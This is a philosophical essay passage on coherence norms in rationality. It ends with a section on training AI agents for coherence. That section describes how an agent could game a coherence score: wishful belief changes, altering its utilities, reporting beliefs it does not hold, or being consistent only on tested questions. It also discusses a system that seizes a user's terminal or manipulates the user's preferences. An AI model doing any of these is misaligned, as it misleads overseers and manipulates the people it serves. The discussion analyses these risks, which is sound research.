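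Structural rationality needs an explanation because its rules look so different. They include not believing contradictions, intending the necessary means to one's ends, and having transitive preferences. In *What is (in)coherence?* (2018), Alex Worsnip looks for what these rules have in common. On his account, a set of attitudes is incoherent if, by the nature of those attitudes, anyone who holds them all is disposed to give up at least one on becoming fully aware of them.

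His main example is someone who intends to tell a friend that her partner is unfaithful, and believes the only way is to phone her today. This person might avoid thinking about the intention and the belief together, and so never intend to phone. But someone who said "I intend to tell her, the only way is to phone today, and I have no intention of phoning" would seem to be joking. Intending something partly means being disposed to intend the means as well, or to drop the plan, once one sees the situation clearly.

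Intransitive preferences can persist in a similar way. A philosopher deciding how to spend Saturday prefers working on an article to volunteering at a homeless shelter, and volunteering to watching television. He may also prefer watching television to working on the article if he never considers all three together.

Worsnip's definition is narrower than the measures in the earlier sections. Someone may be fully aware of twenty probability judgements without noticing that they conflict, because the calculation is too difficult. A betting loss or a probabilistic dependency graph would reveal the inconsistency, but the person may feel no pressure to change the judgements. Worsnip leaves open whether the laws of probability are requirements of coherence.

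In *What (in)coherence is not*, Julian Fink argues that the definition is wrong because it cannot be applied to every case. Suppose you intend to fix your car but have no belief about whether you intend to. If you become fully aware of this, you acquire the missing belief, so no one can find out whether you could sustain having the intention without the belief.

Fink considers two repairs. First, Worsnip could say that a combination is never incoherent if nobody can be fully aware of it. But you might also intend that, if you intend to fix the car, you believe that you intend to fix it. You would then be failing to carry out an intention, which looks incoherent but would not count as incoherent under this repair. Second, Worsnip could use a weaker kind of awareness that does not involve belief. It would then be hard to remain aware of an intention while not believing that you have it, so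 everyone would be incoherent unless they had a belief about each of their attitudes. This is absurd, since an intention can work well without a belief about it.

The objection refutes the claim that the definition covers all incoherence. But it relies on attitudes towards one's own attitudes, and does not apply to ordinary cases of conflicting plans and preferences.

In *Rationality is Not Coherence*, Nora Heinzelmann makes a broader criticism, arguing that the norms of coherence can be impossible to satisfy together. One norm requires people to intend what they judge they ought to do. Another requires them to keep their intentions over time, other things being equal. Suppose someone decides on Monday to take a job in Leeds, and on Tuesday judges that she ought to take one in York, without having reopened her decision. The first norm requires her to intend to go to York, and the second requires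 her to keep intending to go to Leeds. Heinzelmann proposes that rationality consists in responding to the reasons one has, which can settle which job she should intend to take. A defender of coherence could reply that making a new judgement is a way of reopening the decision. The example would then show only that the second norm needs more careful wording.

Evidence can also seem to support inconsistent beliefs. Suppose a historian publishes a book of 100 independent claims, each with a probability of 0.99. She has good reason to believe each claim. But the probability that they are all true is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37, so she also has good reason to believe that the book contains an error. These 101 beliefs cannot all be true. Her probabilities are coherent, and the conflict arises only because she turns them into all-or-nothing beliefs. She can be fully aware of these beliefs and keep them,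 which suggests that they are not incoherent in Worsnip's sense. So this case counts more against a rule that beliefs must be logically consistent than against coherence in general.

Some philosophers, such as Niko Kolodny, accept that there are requirements of coherence but doubt that we always have a reason to obey them. Worsnip compares this possibility to Victorian etiquette, which had real rules that nobody today needs to follow. One can explain much of the appeal of coherence without assuming that it matters in itself. If Ada gives a probability of 0.6 to rain and 0.6 to no rain, her evidence cannot support both figures. Incoherence is therefore a reliable sign of some other fault, though it does not show which attitude has it.

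The best defence of coherence norms treats them as constraints on deliberation. Worsnip takes no side on the question in the 2018 paper, but in *Fitting Things Together* (2021) he argues that incoherence is a reason to exclude a combination of attitudes from deliberation. Someone planning a trip to Paris, for example, should compare going and buying a ticket with staying at home, but need not consider intending to go without intending to buy a ticket. This is plausible, and especially useful to an agent with limited time, who can discard many options without examining the reasons for each. But the agent still needs evidence and reasons to choose among the combinations that remain.

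### Training an agent to be coherent

A score that is useful for describing agents may stop being useful once a developer trains agents to improve it. Suppose an agent correctly believes that the risky act has a 0.4 chance of success, and takes it anyway. The developer measures the agent's regret by the agent's own beliefs and utilities, and rewards any change that lowers that regret.

| Change | Coherence score (lower is better) | Real regret, by the original utilities |
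|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| It takes the safe act | 0 | 0 |
| It raises its belief to 0.6 | 0 | 0.1 |
| It lowers the utility of the safe outcome to 0.3 | 0 | 0.1 |
| It becomes indifferent between all outcomes | 0 | 0.1 |
| It divides every utility by ten | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| It keeps its belief of 0.4 but reports 0.6 | 0 | 0.1 |

Only one of the six changes improves the choice. Raising the belief is wishful thinking, which minimising inconsistency can produce. The last change is worse in one respect, because it makes the agent's reports less honest while leaving the agent as incoherent as before.

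Other scores allow other shortcuts:

- If the score is the divergence from a softmax policy with λ = 0.1, an agent that always takes the safe act can improve its score by taking the risky act 27% of the time.
- If the score is the inconsistency of a probabilistic dependency graph, the agent can drop some of its beliefs or give them less weight.
- If the score is based on purchases, the agent can follow a fixed rule such as spending half of every budget on each good.
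- If the score is an average over the situations the agent meets, the agent can seek out situations without difficult choices, much as a surprise minimiser might seek out a dark room.
- If the developer uses a limited range of questions, the agent can learn to be consistent on those questions alone.

It is unknown how often training would find these shortcuts, and some would be harder to find than others. For example, a developer who also trained the model to predict real events would penalise it for raising its belief to 0.6.

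The most direct safeguard is to let the score change only the agent's acts, a restriction that the expected-utility result for probabilistic dependency graphs also required. The developer would train the agent's beliefs only for accuracy and fix its utilities separately. But the score then does little more than measure regret, and most of the developer's work is supplying accurate beliefs and a suitable goal. This separation would also be hard to achieve in a language model, because the same parameters produce its statements and its choices.

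Coherence training could also make a badly chosen goal more dangerous. Grace gives the example of a company that cycles through three chief executives with different aims, each of whom undoes some of the others' work. A system with conflicting aims wastes effort in the same way, so if its main aim is harmful, removing the conflict makes it better at causing harm.

Wyeth (2025), in *Is alignment reducible to becoming more coherent?*, proposes making the user more coherent instead. Wyeth imagines an AI system that follows the preferences someone expresses through a terminal. Human preferences often conflict, partly because family, friends, culture and governments have shaped them. Wyeth suggests treating alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people want, as a kind of rationality enhancement. The system would help users discover what they would prefer on reflection, and then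 act on those preferences.

Wyeth recognises that this also creates a shortcut. A carelessly designed system would have an incentive to take control of the terminal, or to influence its user, to make the expressed preferences easy to satisfy. This is the same fault as lowering the utility of the safe outcome in the table, except that the system changes the user's preferences instead of its own. Wyeth hopes that a well-designed system could treat a change of user as a conflict within the preferences expressed through the terminal, and so have no incentive to cause one, but describes the idea as incomplete.

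The proposal depends on distinguishing a user who changes their mind because of new information from one the system has manipulated. A coherence score cannot distinguish them, because both may end up with perfectly coherent preferences. Telling them apart would require a standard for how preferences ought to change, and Wyeth expects that finding one will take much more mathematical and philosophical work.
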